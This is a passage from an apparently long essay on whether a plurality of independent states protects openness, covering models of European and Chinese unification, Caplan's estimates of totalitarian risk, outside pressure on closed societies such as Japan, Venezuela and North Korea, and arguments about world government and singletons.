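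Europe's voyages are also a poor measure of how well rivalry corrects states' mistakes. Competition between Portugal, Spain and their rivals spread conquest and the slave trade across the Atlantic, and a king with scruples about either could expect a neighbour to carry it on without him.

### Why Europe was divided and China was unified

Ko and his co-authors explain the difference by the direction of attack. They model a continent as a line along which a government must defend its people. If a single severe threat comes from one end, small states there cannot raise enough money to resist it, so a large state that also taxes the safe regions has an advantage. If smaller threats come from both ends, separate states can each defend their own side better than a distant capital could.

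The severe threat to China came from the nomads of the northern steppe, while Europe faced Scandinavians, Central Asians, Arabs and others from several sides. To test the idea, the economists compared how often nomads attacked over time with whether China was unified. Each additional attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance of unification in the long run. China suffered 2.5 attacks per decade on average, which would imply a chance roughly 16 to 21 points higher than with no attacks. The attacks often followed bad weather on the steppe, so they were less likely to be merely a result of Chinese politics, but the comparison is still not an experiment.

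The model also implies a trade-off between faster growth in peacetime and protection against a general collapse. A unified China avoided wasteful competition, taxed people less and grew faster in peacetime, but when the empire collapsed, it collapsed everywhere. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that each killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe, although they warn that the death tolls are highly speculative. European wars were more frequent but rarely brought down a whole society.

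*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tested Diamond's famous argument that mountains, forests and indented coasts kept Europe divided. Critics had replied that China is more mountainous, with a third of its traditional farming region above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6 per cent of Europe. The economists suspected that the location of the mountains mattered more than their total area.

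They divided the world's land into 65,641 hexagons, each small enough to cross on foot in about two days, and made every hexagon a separate state in 1000 BCE. They then simulated 2,500 years of history in steps of five years. Fertile hexagons are more likely to fight. When states i and j go to war, the chance that i wins and takes the contested hexagon is:

π_i = Y_i/(Y_i + Y_j) × 1/(1 + g)

Here Y is the total farm output of a state's territory, and g measures how much rough terrain, heat or cold hinders an army. On easy ground, where g is 0, a state with three times its neighbour's output wins 75 per cent of the time. On rough ground, where g is 2, it wins 25 per cent of the time, its neighbour wins about 8 per cent, and two thirds of wars change nothing. Border regions may also break away, especially from large states.

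To measure unity, the economists squared each state's share of a region's territory and added the results. A single state scores 1, and five equal states score 0.2. Over 30 simulations, China approached 1 by the year 1500 while Europe stayed at about 0.2. They then removed parts of the geography to see which mattered:

| Change to the simulated world | Result |
|---|---|
| None | China unifies and Europe stays divided |
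| Mountains, seas and climate no longer hinder conquest | Europe also unifies, but centuries after China |
| All land is equally fertile | Almost the same as with no change |
| Both changes together | China and Europe unify at a similar pace |

Either kind of geography could therefore produce the difference on its own. Northern China is a large, flat and fertile plain, and whoever controlled it could overwhelm the remaining regions. Europe's good land is split among several separate areas of similar size. When the economists started the simulation with the map of 250 CE, the Roman Empire never returned after a collapse, but China always reunited.

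The model fits less well elsewhere. It first predicted large states across sub-Saharan Africa and empires in Argentina and the eastern United States. The economists improved the fit by allowing for tropical disease, Africa's relative isolation, the slow spread of maize and the use of bird droppings as fertiliser in Peru. These adjustments are reasonable, but the economists made them after seeing the errors. *Networks and the Resilience and Fall of Empires* (2018) uses a model of transport links, which suggests that holding China together took more resources than holding the Mediterranean together. If that is right, ease of movement alone does not explain why China repeatedly reunified. *A model for the emergence of geopolitical division* (2010) reports that Jones, too, thought geometry alone could not account for Europe's states.

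Neither team simulated alliances. Alliances matter greatly to the argument for plurality, which fails if closed societies can conquer all the rest. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues expect that alliances would strengthen their result. In Europe, several states of similar size could combine against Charles V, Louis XIV or Napoleon. In China, once one state held the northern plain, weaker states had more reason to join it than to resist. Whether states combine against an aggressor may therefore depend on how evenly power is already spread.

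### From division to openness

These studies explain why Europe was divided, but do not test whether division made it more open or inventive. Europe and China also differed in many other ways, including religion, family structure and access to the Americas, so comparing the two regions cannot isolate the effect of division. Using geography as a natural experiment would not solve the problem, because the coasts that helped to divide Europe also made trade easier.

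Other periods and places complicate the claim. Ko and colleagues count 61 states in Europe in the year 900 and 114 in 1300, yet China was the most economically developed region in the world for much of history. Southeast Asia was even more fragmented than Europe and had no industrial revolution. Defenders reply that its states were too small and fragile, and that rivalry helps only when states are medium-sized and share a market in ideas. They may be right, but each added condition makes the theory fit Europe more closely and leaves fewer other cases to test it on.

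Song China (960–1279) presents the opposite difficulty. The dynasty governed most of the country for its first century and a half, and during its rule Chinese people developed movable type, gunpowder weapons, paper money and the navigational compass. A large unified state can evidently be very inventive. However, the Song always had rivals. The Liao empire held northern territory that the Song wanted back, and the Jin, another northern power, conquered half the country in 1127. The dynasty's achievements could therefore count as evidence for either side.

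The fall of the Song dynasty shows that rivalry can also distract a government. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the Song court remained preoccupied with recovering lost territory despite decades of evidence that the Mongols had become powerful. The Mongols completed their conquest of the Song in 1279.

War is the most obvious harm of rivalry. The Chinese figures suggest that division need not mean more deaths, but they end in 1750. In the twentieth century, two wars that began among Europe's rival states killed tens of millions of people, and nuclear weapons have since made a general war far more dangerous. Divided regions survived their earlier wars, but this is weak evidence that they would survive another.

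### Selection for strength over openness

Rivalry may also gradually replace open societies with stronger ones. During China's Warring States period (475–221 BCE), for example, competing courts employed philosophers of many schools, including Confucians who travelled between rulers offering advice. But the same rivalry led governments to conscript peasants, register land and tighten their control. The state of Qin did this most effectively and conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BCE. According to the traditional account, its emperor ordered privately owned philosophical and historical books to be burned eight years later.

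Poland is a European example. In 1791 its parliament adopted a constitution that strengthened a notoriously weak government and kept an elected legislature. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. Polish exiles could go to other European states, but those states did not prevent the partition.

The formula from the simulations shows how selection of this kind could work. Suppose a government can extract 50 per cent more from the same land by suppressing dissent. On easy ground, it would win 60 per cent of its wars against an otherwise equal neighbour. On rough ground, it would win 20 per cent and lose 13 per cent, so defensible terrain would slow the selection but not change its direction.

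Repression may not make a state stronger. In the eighteenth century Britain could borrow more cheaply than France, partly because lenders trusted its parliament, which controlled taxes. Small commercial republics such as Venice and the Netherlands survived for centuries among much larger monarchies, and the political scientist Scott Abramson attributes their survival to their wealth. Whether competition favours openness therefore depends on what wins wars at the time. If victory requires willing taxpayers and inventive citizens, open societies have an advantage, but they could lose it when technology changes.

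Assadi generalises this worry in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* He defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, so farming spread without anyone having to prefer it.

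Assadi argues that three things could each stop such a process, and considers them in order:

1. A world government could forbid practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people do not want.
2. Without one, states might coordinate well enough to give up these practices together.
3. Without coordination either, defence might be so much easier than attack that each society could ignore its competitors.

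If competition would inevitably determine the future without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, the chance that it does so is at least the chance that all three are missing. As an illustration, someone might put the chance of no world government at 80 per cent, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 70 per cent, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are missing at 60 per cent. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 per cent, provided that humanity survives. Assadi argues that a person must be very confident about at least one stage to dismiss the danger, but he does not argue for any particular figure.

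He also leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad, since the modern world came largely from unplanned competition and contains much that is good. But rivalry can impair the capacity for correction that it is supposed to protect. A society that recognises a mistake but cannot stop making it without losing ground to its rivals has lost part of that capacity, even if its press is free and its elections are fair.

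A world government would end the rivalry, but it would also end the independence that the argument for plurality relies on. Supporters of plurality therefore have to hope that states coordinate or that defence becomes easier than attack. If defence were much easier, open societies could keep customs that made them weaker, as hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands could when the sea protected them from farming peoples. Closed governments could also fall behind without penalty, and outsiders could then influence them only by offering refuge and setting a better example.

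### Whether rulers can limit rivalry

Competition does not force every decision. Governments cooperated to phase out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries develop civilian nuclear power but withholds that help from those it finds seeking nuclear weapons. Assadi also notes that disadvantageous practices can last a long time. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the rules could make those countries more competitive. Constitutions and religions have also kept features that bring no obvious advantage.

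He thinks this freedom may not last. Modern societies are rich enough to tolerate some inefficiency, but if economic growth eventually stops while populations keep growing, people may again live close to subsistence. Technology also now changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate institutions that are slightly less effective, but it could start eliminating them again if progress slowed.

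The agreements that matter most are also harder to make than the one on CFCs, because they could leave a country open to invasion. Assadi gives the example of two states that agree the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid fighting by giving it 60 per cent of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would then prevent it from demanding more. He suggests that states could deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they broke an agreement, though someone would have to hold the money.

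Rivals have sometimes limited their weapons without such guarantees. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to restrict the size of their battle fleets, and for more than a decade the treaty restrained an expensive naval arms race. It suited the governments because they wanted to save money and could count each other's battleships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

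## Example, pressure and force from outside a closed society

Example, pressure and invasion by open societies have each helped a closed society reopen at least once, but most reopenings have begun from within. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and found that in more than two thirds of them, rulers who were trying to prevent democracy made mistakes that weakened their hold on power. *How Freedom Is Won*, a study of dictatorships that fell over three decades, gives much of the credit to strikes, boycotts and mass protests.

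Outsiders can still matter in such cases, sometimes unintentionally. Argentina's military government invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost the war to Britain and allowed an election the next year. Britain had fought to recover territory. *When Democracy Breaks*, a collection of case studies, however, attributes Argentina's return to democracy largely to forces inside the country.

### Why the most repressive governments softened

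The economist Bryan Caplan argues that open societies can undermine closed ones merely by existing. His essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), concerns totalitarian governments, which try to remake human behaviour through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. The main ones did not last long, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky.

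Caplan attributes the end of the Nazi, Soviet and Maoist systems largely to luck. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and with a less aggressive foreign policy he would probably have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. Caplan thinks their systems ended because later leaders would not go on inflicting such suffering, and he rejects the common view that they ended because they did not work.

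Their weak point was succession. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, released most of the forced labourers. Deng Xiaoping, who won power after Mao's death, in effect privatized farming. The Soviet leaders who removed Khrushchev suppressed public discussion of the party's crimes, but they grew old, and in 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev as leader. The Soviet Union collapsed six years later. Caplan thinks the party could have avoided this by considering only hardliners for the job.

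He argues that successors softened mainly because freer countries existed alongside their own. News of higher living standards leaked in despite censorship, and senior officials, who were the most likely to see them at first hand, came to doubt their own system. Totalitarian rulers can shield their successors from such doubts by cutting off contact, as Albania and North Korea did, but their country then struggles to borrow foreign ideas and falls behind. After a few generations, the government may be so weak that its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

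The dilemma disappears if no free country is left. A totalitarian world government could stagnate safely, since no rival could overtake it and its officials would have nothing better to compare it with. Caplan thinks that a few totalitarian states dividing the world among themselves, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would also be more stable than those of the twentieth century. The main danger to them would be secession, because any new country might liberalise and embarrass the others.

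Caplan notes that the argument applies much less to ordinary authoritarian governments. These governments can allow foreign travel if their people live reasonably well, because the comparison with life abroad is less painful. China after Mao fits this description. Deng toured Japanese factories in 1978 and encouraged his country to learn from foreign industry, but China did not adopt competitive national elections.

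### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years, and then last for at least a thousand, at 5 per cent. He also gives estimates for particular circumstances:

| Circumstance | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None specified | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents control its use | 3% |
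| The same technology, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

By Caplan's estimates, the risk is 250 times higher in a world that becomes one country than in a world that keeps at least as many countries as it has now. He admits that these figures involve guesswork, and they do not fit easily with the rest of his essay. If a single country would bring a 25 per cent risk, a total risk of 5 per cent implies that the chance of a single country is at most 20 per cent. Yet he also writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least 50 per cent, the total risk should be at least 12.5 per cent. He may have meant a world government that leaves countries formally separate.

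Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect humanity from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that a world government would almost certainly begin as a democracy but might later become totalitarian, with no free country outside it. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the risk much lower than Caplan's 5 per cent and argues that greater global unity could help to prevent other catastrophes. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because the review treats Caplan's figure as the chance of perpetual totalitarianism, but he asked only about totalitarianism lasting a thousand years.

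### What brought down the Soviet Union

Caplan's account depends on the Western example having changed the minds of people near the top, and there is good evidence that it did. Gorbachev travelled in western Europe in the 1970s and later recalled wondering why people in his own country lived less well. Alexander Yakovlev, his main ally in relaxing censorship, had studied at Columbia University and spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. The historian Stephen Kotkin also stresses the leaders' beliefs in *Armageddon Averted* (2001). He describes the Soviet Union of the early 1980s as stagnant but stable, and thinks it could have lasted considerably longer if Gorbachev's generation had not tried to reform it.

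But Kotkin's reformers were idealists who hoped to save socialism, whereas Caplan's had lost faith in it. Other explanations give the West a smaller role. Vladislav Zubok's *Collapse* (2021) emphasises Gorbachev's economic reforms, which wrecked the state's finances, and his reluctance to use force. Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's first economic reforms after communism, pointed to the fall in oil prices in the mid-1980s, which made it hard for the Soviet Union to pay for imported grain. The political scientist Mark Beissinger showed in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002) how protest in one Soviet republic encouraged protest in others.

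These explanations are compatible. Comparison with the West helps explain why Gorbachev wanted reform, while money and nationalism help explain why he lost control of it. A free neighbour may therefore have been necessary for the collapse but far from sufficient. One case cannot settle this, and Caplan himself counts the fall of the whole Soviet bloc as basically a single observation, because its governments fell together.

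### Ties to the West

The years after the Cold War provide more cases. Levitsky and Way (2010), in *Competitive Authoritarianism*, followed 35 countries where, in the early 1990s, opposition parties could seriously compete for power but the government abused the state to put them at a disadvantage. The two political scientists examined each country's *linkage* to the West, meaning the density of its ties and its exchange of goods, people and information with the United States and the European Union. They also considered Western *leverage*, a government's vulnerability to Western pressure. Grouped by region, their results for 1990 to 2008 were:

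| Region | Countries | Became democracies | Rulers fell, but no lasting democracy followed | Rulers or their chosen successors stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Americas | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 14 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Former Soviet Union | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Asia | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Linkage was high in Eastern Europe and the Americas, and low in most of Africa and the former Soviet Union. No authoritarian government in a high-linkage country survived to 2008, and nearly every change of government there led to democracy, even where conditions at home were unfavourable, as in Guyana and Romania. Levitsky and Way argue that close ties make abuses more visible abroad, make a Western response more likely, and give more people at home a reason to fear isolation.

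Where countries had few close ties to the West, the outcome depended mainly on how well organised the ruling party and the state were. Western pressure could bring down a weak government, but the next one was often authoritarian too, as in Georgia, Malawi and Zambia.

Pressure changed the form of government more than its substance. In 1990 the United States, Britain and France announced that they would link aid to democracy and human rights. The number of legal one-party states in sub-Saharan Africa fell from 29 in 1989 to none in 1994. But Western governments looked mainly at whether a country held multiparty elections, and many rulers found they could hold them while harassing journalists and spending public money on their own campaigns.

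Linkage was not distributed at random, so something else about these regions may explain part of the difference. The European Union could also offer membership on condition of full democracy, a reward few other outsiders could match. *External Influence and Democratization* (2014) describes how local elites in Ukraine and Belarus could strengthen or weaken ties with outsiders, so close ties may partly result from rulers' willingness to open up. Because Levitsky and Way left out countries with no legal contest for power, such as China and Cuba, their results are better evidence about half-open societies than about fully closed ones.

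The effect also weakened with time. In *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2020) found that, of the same 35 countries, 21 had become democracies at some point, but six of those had relapsed by 2019. Russia, which they had classed as competitive until 2007, had since become fully authoritarian. Hungary, once a stable democracy with close Western ties, had become competitive authoritarian. The European Union took little action against its government between 2010 and 2018.

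Levitsky and Way attribute the change to what local elites expected. After a stolen election in the Dominican Republic in 1994, powerful people broke with the government because they feared for their country's standing with the United States. After a disputed presidential election in Honduras under the first Trump administration, business leaders and army officers saw no such risk and felt little need to break with their government. Ties to an open society restrain a ruler only while the people around him expect that society to act.

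### Japan after the American fleet

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into Edo Bay, now Tokyo Bay. For more than two centuries Japan's military government, the shogunate, had restricted foreign contact mainly to Chinese and Dutch traders at Nagasaki and a few links with neighbouring peoples. Perry returned with a larger fleet in 1854 and obtained a treaty that opened two ports to American ships. A second treaty, in 1858, allowed trade at more ports, limited Japan's control over its tariffs and placed Americans in Japan under American law.

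None of this gave Japanese people a way to remove their rulers. Perry wanted supplies, trade and better treatment for shipwrecked sailors, and the United States itself held more than three million people in slavery. The shogunate took the unusual step of asking the regional lords how to answer him, but it later imprisoned many critics of the 1858 treaty and executed several.

The pressure nevertheless helped bring down the shogunate. Its opponents used the treaties to discredit it, and in 1868 a coalition led by samurai from rival domains took power in the emperor's name. The new leaders sent missions abroad and copied foreign schools, railways and armies. Japan's first elected parliament met in 1890, 37 years after Perry's arrival. Only about 1 per cent of the population could vote, and the cabinet did not answer to parliament. Political parties later gained real influence, but the military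 dominated the government in the 1930s.

By then Japan had seized Taiwan, Korea and Manchuria. Forced contact had made it far better at borrowing technology and conquering its neighbours, but had not given its people lasting control over their government. Contact can therefore make a closed society more dangerous if its rulers learn how to fight before its people know how to remove them.

### Germany, Japan and the record of imposed change

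Japan's government became fully answerable to voters only after the country lost a war. Under an American-led occupation, women voted for the first time in 1946, and a constitution that took effect in 1947 made the cabinet responsible to parliament. The Western occupiers of Germany also oversaw a return to free elections, and West Germany was founded in 1949. These are the clearest examples of outsiders reopening closed societies by force. But defeat alone was not enough to open a society, since the Soviet occupation of eastern Germany led to another closed state.

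*Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) examined 70 cases from the twentieth century in which one state forced out the leader of another. Because governments do not choose their targets at random, the study compared these countries with similar ones where this had not happened. On average, the targets became little more democratic, and they were no more likely than the comparison countries to become stable democracies. The Belfer Center's summary of the study, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, adds that democracies were no better than autocracies at making their targets democratic, and that the United States did no better than other democracies.

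Removing a leader and leaving the institutions in place was the least successful approach. The coups that the United States backed in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973 led to dictatorships. Foreign powers did better when they built new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, but only in countries that already had a developed economy, little ethnic division and some experience of representative government, as Germany and Japan did. Poor and weak states, which are the easiest to invade, are the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

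Force also restored democracies that an invader had recently overthrown, such as France, Belgium and the Netherlands in the Second World War. Monten and Downes point out that these cases are little evidence of whether force can create democracy where none existed. They are better evidence for the value of having many independent societies, because nobody could have restored those governments if Germany had also conquered Britain and the United States.

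In *Article Review 26*, the political scientist Mark Peceny (2014) doubts that the sample is broad enough, because it omits cases such as El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pressed an ally to liberalise without deposing its leader. Including such cases might make intervention look more successful, though including failed attempts would have the opposite effect. He also notes that institution-building is clearly associated with democracy in the full data, and that the association becomes weak only when the comparison is limited to closely matched countries. The evidence against merely replacing a leader is therefore stronger than the evidence against long reconstruction efforts.

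Such efforts can also do great harm. The Belfer Center brief counts about 4,500 American military deaths and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilian deaths in the Iraq war, after which Iraq was barely more democratic than before. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) studied two centuries of imposed regime change and found that it made civil war in the target country more likely and conflict with the intervening state no less likely.

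The latest test is Venezuela, where American forces captured the president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Within days Downes suggested that this might prove to be more the removal of a leader than a change of regime, according to Defense Priorities' *Trump's new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026). Tarre (2026), in *Venezuela's Best Chance for Democracy*, was more hopeful, pointing to activists' return to the streets and to the extraordinary leverage the United States had through its control of the oilfields and the threat of more force.

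*Sin elecciones a la vista* (Rey Maté, 2026) reported in September that Washington still considered Venezuela unready for an election. In late October Rodríguez promised a vote under a "renewed" electoral authority but set no date (MercoPress, *I am the right person*, 2026). Outside force has removed one ruler, but so far it has not given Venezuelans a way to remove the next. Ten months is too short to judge, though, and Venezuela's decades of competitive elections before Hugo Chávez improve its chances.

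### North Korea beside a free and rich neighbour

North Korea is the strongest evidence that a good example may not reopen a closed society. Its people share a language and a long history with South Koreans, who have grown rich and have held free presidential elections since 1987. The Bank of Korea estimates that income per person is almost thirty times as high in the South. After nearly four decades beside this example, North Korea is still among the most closed societies in the world.

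In North Korea, power passed from father to son in 1994 and again in 2011, but neither heir softened the regime as much as Khrushchev or Deng had softened theirs. Kim Jong Un, the present ruler, attended school in Switzerland, so he had seen a rich democracy. Caplan expected such experience to weaken an heir's commitment. But an heir may value his position more than his country's prosperity, and East Germany's disappearance gave the Kims reason to fear that their state would not survive opening up.

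Caplan also expected that a hermit state's neighbours would eventually overwhelm it. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and invading it would now be extremely dangerous however poor it becomes. It also depends heavily on trade with China, so it is not a complete hermit state.

The South's example does reach people in the North. In 2020 North Korea adopted a law with penalties up to death for distributing South Korean films and music, which suggests that many people wanted them. But those who learn about a better life have few ways to act on it. The number of North Koreans reaching the South fell from 2,914 in 2009 to 236 in 2024, as border controls tightened. In mid-2025 South Korea turned off its loudspeakers at the border, and its intelligence service suspended radio broadcasts to the North. An open society may cut back its broadcasts to a closed one when it wants calmer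 relations.

North Korea casts more doubt on whether plurality keeps people inside a closed society safe than on the other two things plurality might protect. A famine there in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people. Food from abroad, including from South Korea, probably saved many others, but the North Korean government controlled much of its distribution.

The case also shows that a free neighbour does not reliably reopen a closed society within a generation. It does not show that the neighbour has no effect, because even in the favourable version of the Levins model, where closed societies reopen after 30 years on average, more than a quarter would still be closed after 39.

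One society's closure does not affect humanity's overall capacity for correction. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, partly on the pretext of a threat from sympathisers of North Korea. Parliament voted against the decree within hours, the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, and voters chose a successor in June. After seventy years next to a closed state, South Korea still had the means to stop him.

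### How closed governments help one another

Closed governments can also keep one another in power. Levitsky and Way describe how China and Russia shielded authoritarian governments in their own regions in the 1990s and began to do so worldwide in the 2000s. Venezuela gave Nicaragua cheap oil and an estimated $4.5 billion in aid, which made Western pressure easier to resist. Cambodia's ruler, Hun Sen, allowed competitive elections in the 1990s under intense foreign pressure. As that pressure declined and China supported him, he banned the main opposition party.

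In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a United Nations panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea, and the two countries signed a mutual defence treaty. North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to help Russia in its war against Ukraine. Both governments publicly confirmed the deployment in April 2025. The next month, a monitoring team set up by eleven governments reported that Russia had supplied North Korea with air-defence equipment and more oil than the sanctions allowed. As a result, economic isolation, the main peaceful form of pressure on North Korea, has become much less effective.

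Governments also copy one another's methods of control. Other countries have imitated Russia's 2012 "foreign agents" law, which burdens and stigmatises groups that receive money from abroad. In 2025 El Salvador adopted a similar law with a 30 per cent tax on foreign donations, and another took effect in Georgia. The Georgian government said it had copied an American law of 1938, so open societies can also supply the model.

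Outside societies can also supply equipment for censorship. In *Shadows of Control* (2025), Amnesty International traced Pakistan's new internet filter to a Chinese company, Geedge Networks, but found that firms in the United States and France had provided components. This trade, together with the arrests of exiles that Freedom House recorded, makes it easier for a closed government to suppress criticism at home and abroad.

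This cooperation has limits. Levitsky and Way judged in 2020 that China and Russia mostly wanted to support useful allies and weaken rivals, and did little to promote autocracy for its own sake. Russia had even backed opposition forces in autocratic Kyrgyzstan and Moldova. Russia's air force and Iran's militias had kept Bashar al-Assad in power in Syria for years, but both countries were overstretched when rebels advanced in late 2024, and his government fell in less than two weeks. Russia and China condemned the capture of Maduro in 2026, but neither fought to prevent it.

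## World government and dominance by a single power

Refuge, example, pressure and invasion all come from outside a closed society. A single authority over the whole world would end all of these influences, because no society would remain outside it. Some writers nevertheless think humanity will eventually come under one authority, or will need one to survive.

### What a singleton is

In a singleton, one agency makes the decisions at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, specifies that this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effectively controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

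The definition doesn't specify who or what the agency is. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could overpower. It need not have a ruler. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another over everyone else. Once enough people follow it, the rest have a selfish reason to join, and the code may end up directing the whole world.

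A united world is therefore not necessarily a closed one. A world republic whose voters could dismiss its leaders would pass Popper's test, which two hundred separate dictatorships would all fail. The universal code is harder to classify because it has no leaders to dismiss. Anyone who openly rejected one of its rules would lose everyone else's favour, so people might keep obeying a rule that most of them privately thought wrong.

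Even if a singleton starts as an open society, no other society could rescue it if it closed. Bostrom adds that no competitor could overtake it if it stagnated or adopted a ruinous economic system. The lack of competitors is also why Caplan thought a totalitarian world government could last so long.

### Kant on universal monarchy

Immanuel Kant made the best-known philosophical objection to world government, though he partly favoured the idea. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that states, like individuals, should give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state that would eventually include all nations. But he saw that governments "reject in practice what is correct in theory", so he settled for an alliance of independent states that would prevent war. He called this alliance a "negative surrogate" for a world republic.

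Kant opposed a universal monarchy, in which one power overruns the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) finds two fears in his argument. One is that such a state would be too strong, a "soulless despotism" that crushed people's capacity for good. The other is that it would be too weak, because laws lose their force as a government extends its range, so the despotism would finally collapse into anarchy. Kant preferred a peace resting on a balance between vigorously competing powers, and thought that differences of language and religion would help keep peoples apart. The philosopher John Rawls repeated both fears in 1999, writing that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife.

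Kant's second fear, that a universal despotism would collapse into anarchy, offers some reassurance because the despotism would at least end. But his prediction reflects the technology of his time, when a message from Europe to India took months. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, a government could watch the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. With such surveillance, a universal despotism might never collapse as Kant predicted.

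### Somin's three dangers

The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes a more recent case against world government in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He opposes world government because he thinks people need somewhere else to go, a reason related to his support for free trade and largely open borders. He describes three dangers, from the most likely to the most serious.

The most likely danger is that a world government would impose the same policies on very different peoples and end the competition that pushes governments to improve. Somin's example is a plan for a 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational firms. About 140 governments have endorsed it, but he doubts that it can succeed without a powerful world authority. Supporters of the tax could draw the opposite lesson, that countries that keep undercutting one another to attract investment may all collect less than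 their voters want, and that only joint action can correct this.

The next danger is that people could no longer move away from a government they dislike. Somin argues that people choose more carefully where to live than how to vote, because moving changes a person's life while one vote almost never decides an election. Voters would find it even harder to follow the policies of a government responsible for the whole world. He concedes that a world government might open the borders between its regions. That could give people far more choice about where to live, but every place would still be under the same ultimate authority.

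The gravest danger is a despotism that no outsider can restrain. Today's dictators have some reason to fear foreign intervention, but a world government with the only nuclear weapons could destroy a rebellious city without fearing retaliation. Somin also doubts that a democratic world government would stay democratic, since most of the people it governed would have little experience of democracy. If the risk of dictatorship is 1 per cent a year, as he supposes, the chance that the democracy falls within a century is 63 per cent. He gives the figure as 37 per cent, which is actually the chance that it survives. If ten independent democracies each ran the same yearly risk, from separate causes, the chance that all ten would fall within the century would be only about 1 per cent.

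### Wendt's inevitable world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He thinks one is inevitable and guesses that it will emerge within 100 to 200 years. His theory is that people and groups want others to recognise them as equals with rights, while rivalry between states keeps making weapons more destructive, so denying that recognition by force becomes more and more dangerous.

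Wendt describes five stages, each of which solves a problem that the one before it leaves open:

1. In a system of states, governments treat one another as enemies without rights. Some conquer their neighbours, and evenly matched rivals fight until they see that it is pointless.
2. In a society of states, governments respect one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. Better weapons make these wars deadlier, and people become less willing to die in them.
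3. In a world society, states settle their disputes peacefully, but none has a duty to help another that an aggressor attacks.
4. Under collective security, all states defend one another, but any of them can still leave and rearm.
5. In a world state, a common authority enforces everyone's rights.

States may slip back or skip a stage, but Wendt argues that every stage before the last is unstable. He expects the great powers to resist longest because they gain most from their independence. But as destructive weapons spread to small states and terrorist groups, even great powers will find it harder to protect themselves alone.

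He replies to Kant that a despotic world empire would not last, because subjects it did not treat as equals would keep trying to break away. If Germany and its allies had conquered the world in the Second World War, he thinks, they would have had to accept the conquered peoples as equals or face revolts that broke up their empire. He also argues that sovereign states are already despotic towards foreigners, because they can use force against them without answering to them. He cites the civilians American forces killed in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

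But people can break away from an empire only if they can organise a revolt, and Wendt himself writes that a world state could prevent secession. Rulers with good enough surveillance might frustrate their subjects' desire for equality for centuries. In the terms of the adapted Levins model, Wendt assumes that closed societies always have some internal source of reopening, an assumption that new technology puts in doubt. Vaughn Shannon also disputed the claim of inevitability, arguing in the exchange *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon and Wendt, 2005) that it conflicts with Wendt's own school of thought, which holds that world politics depends on what states and people make of it.

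### Technologies that might need global control

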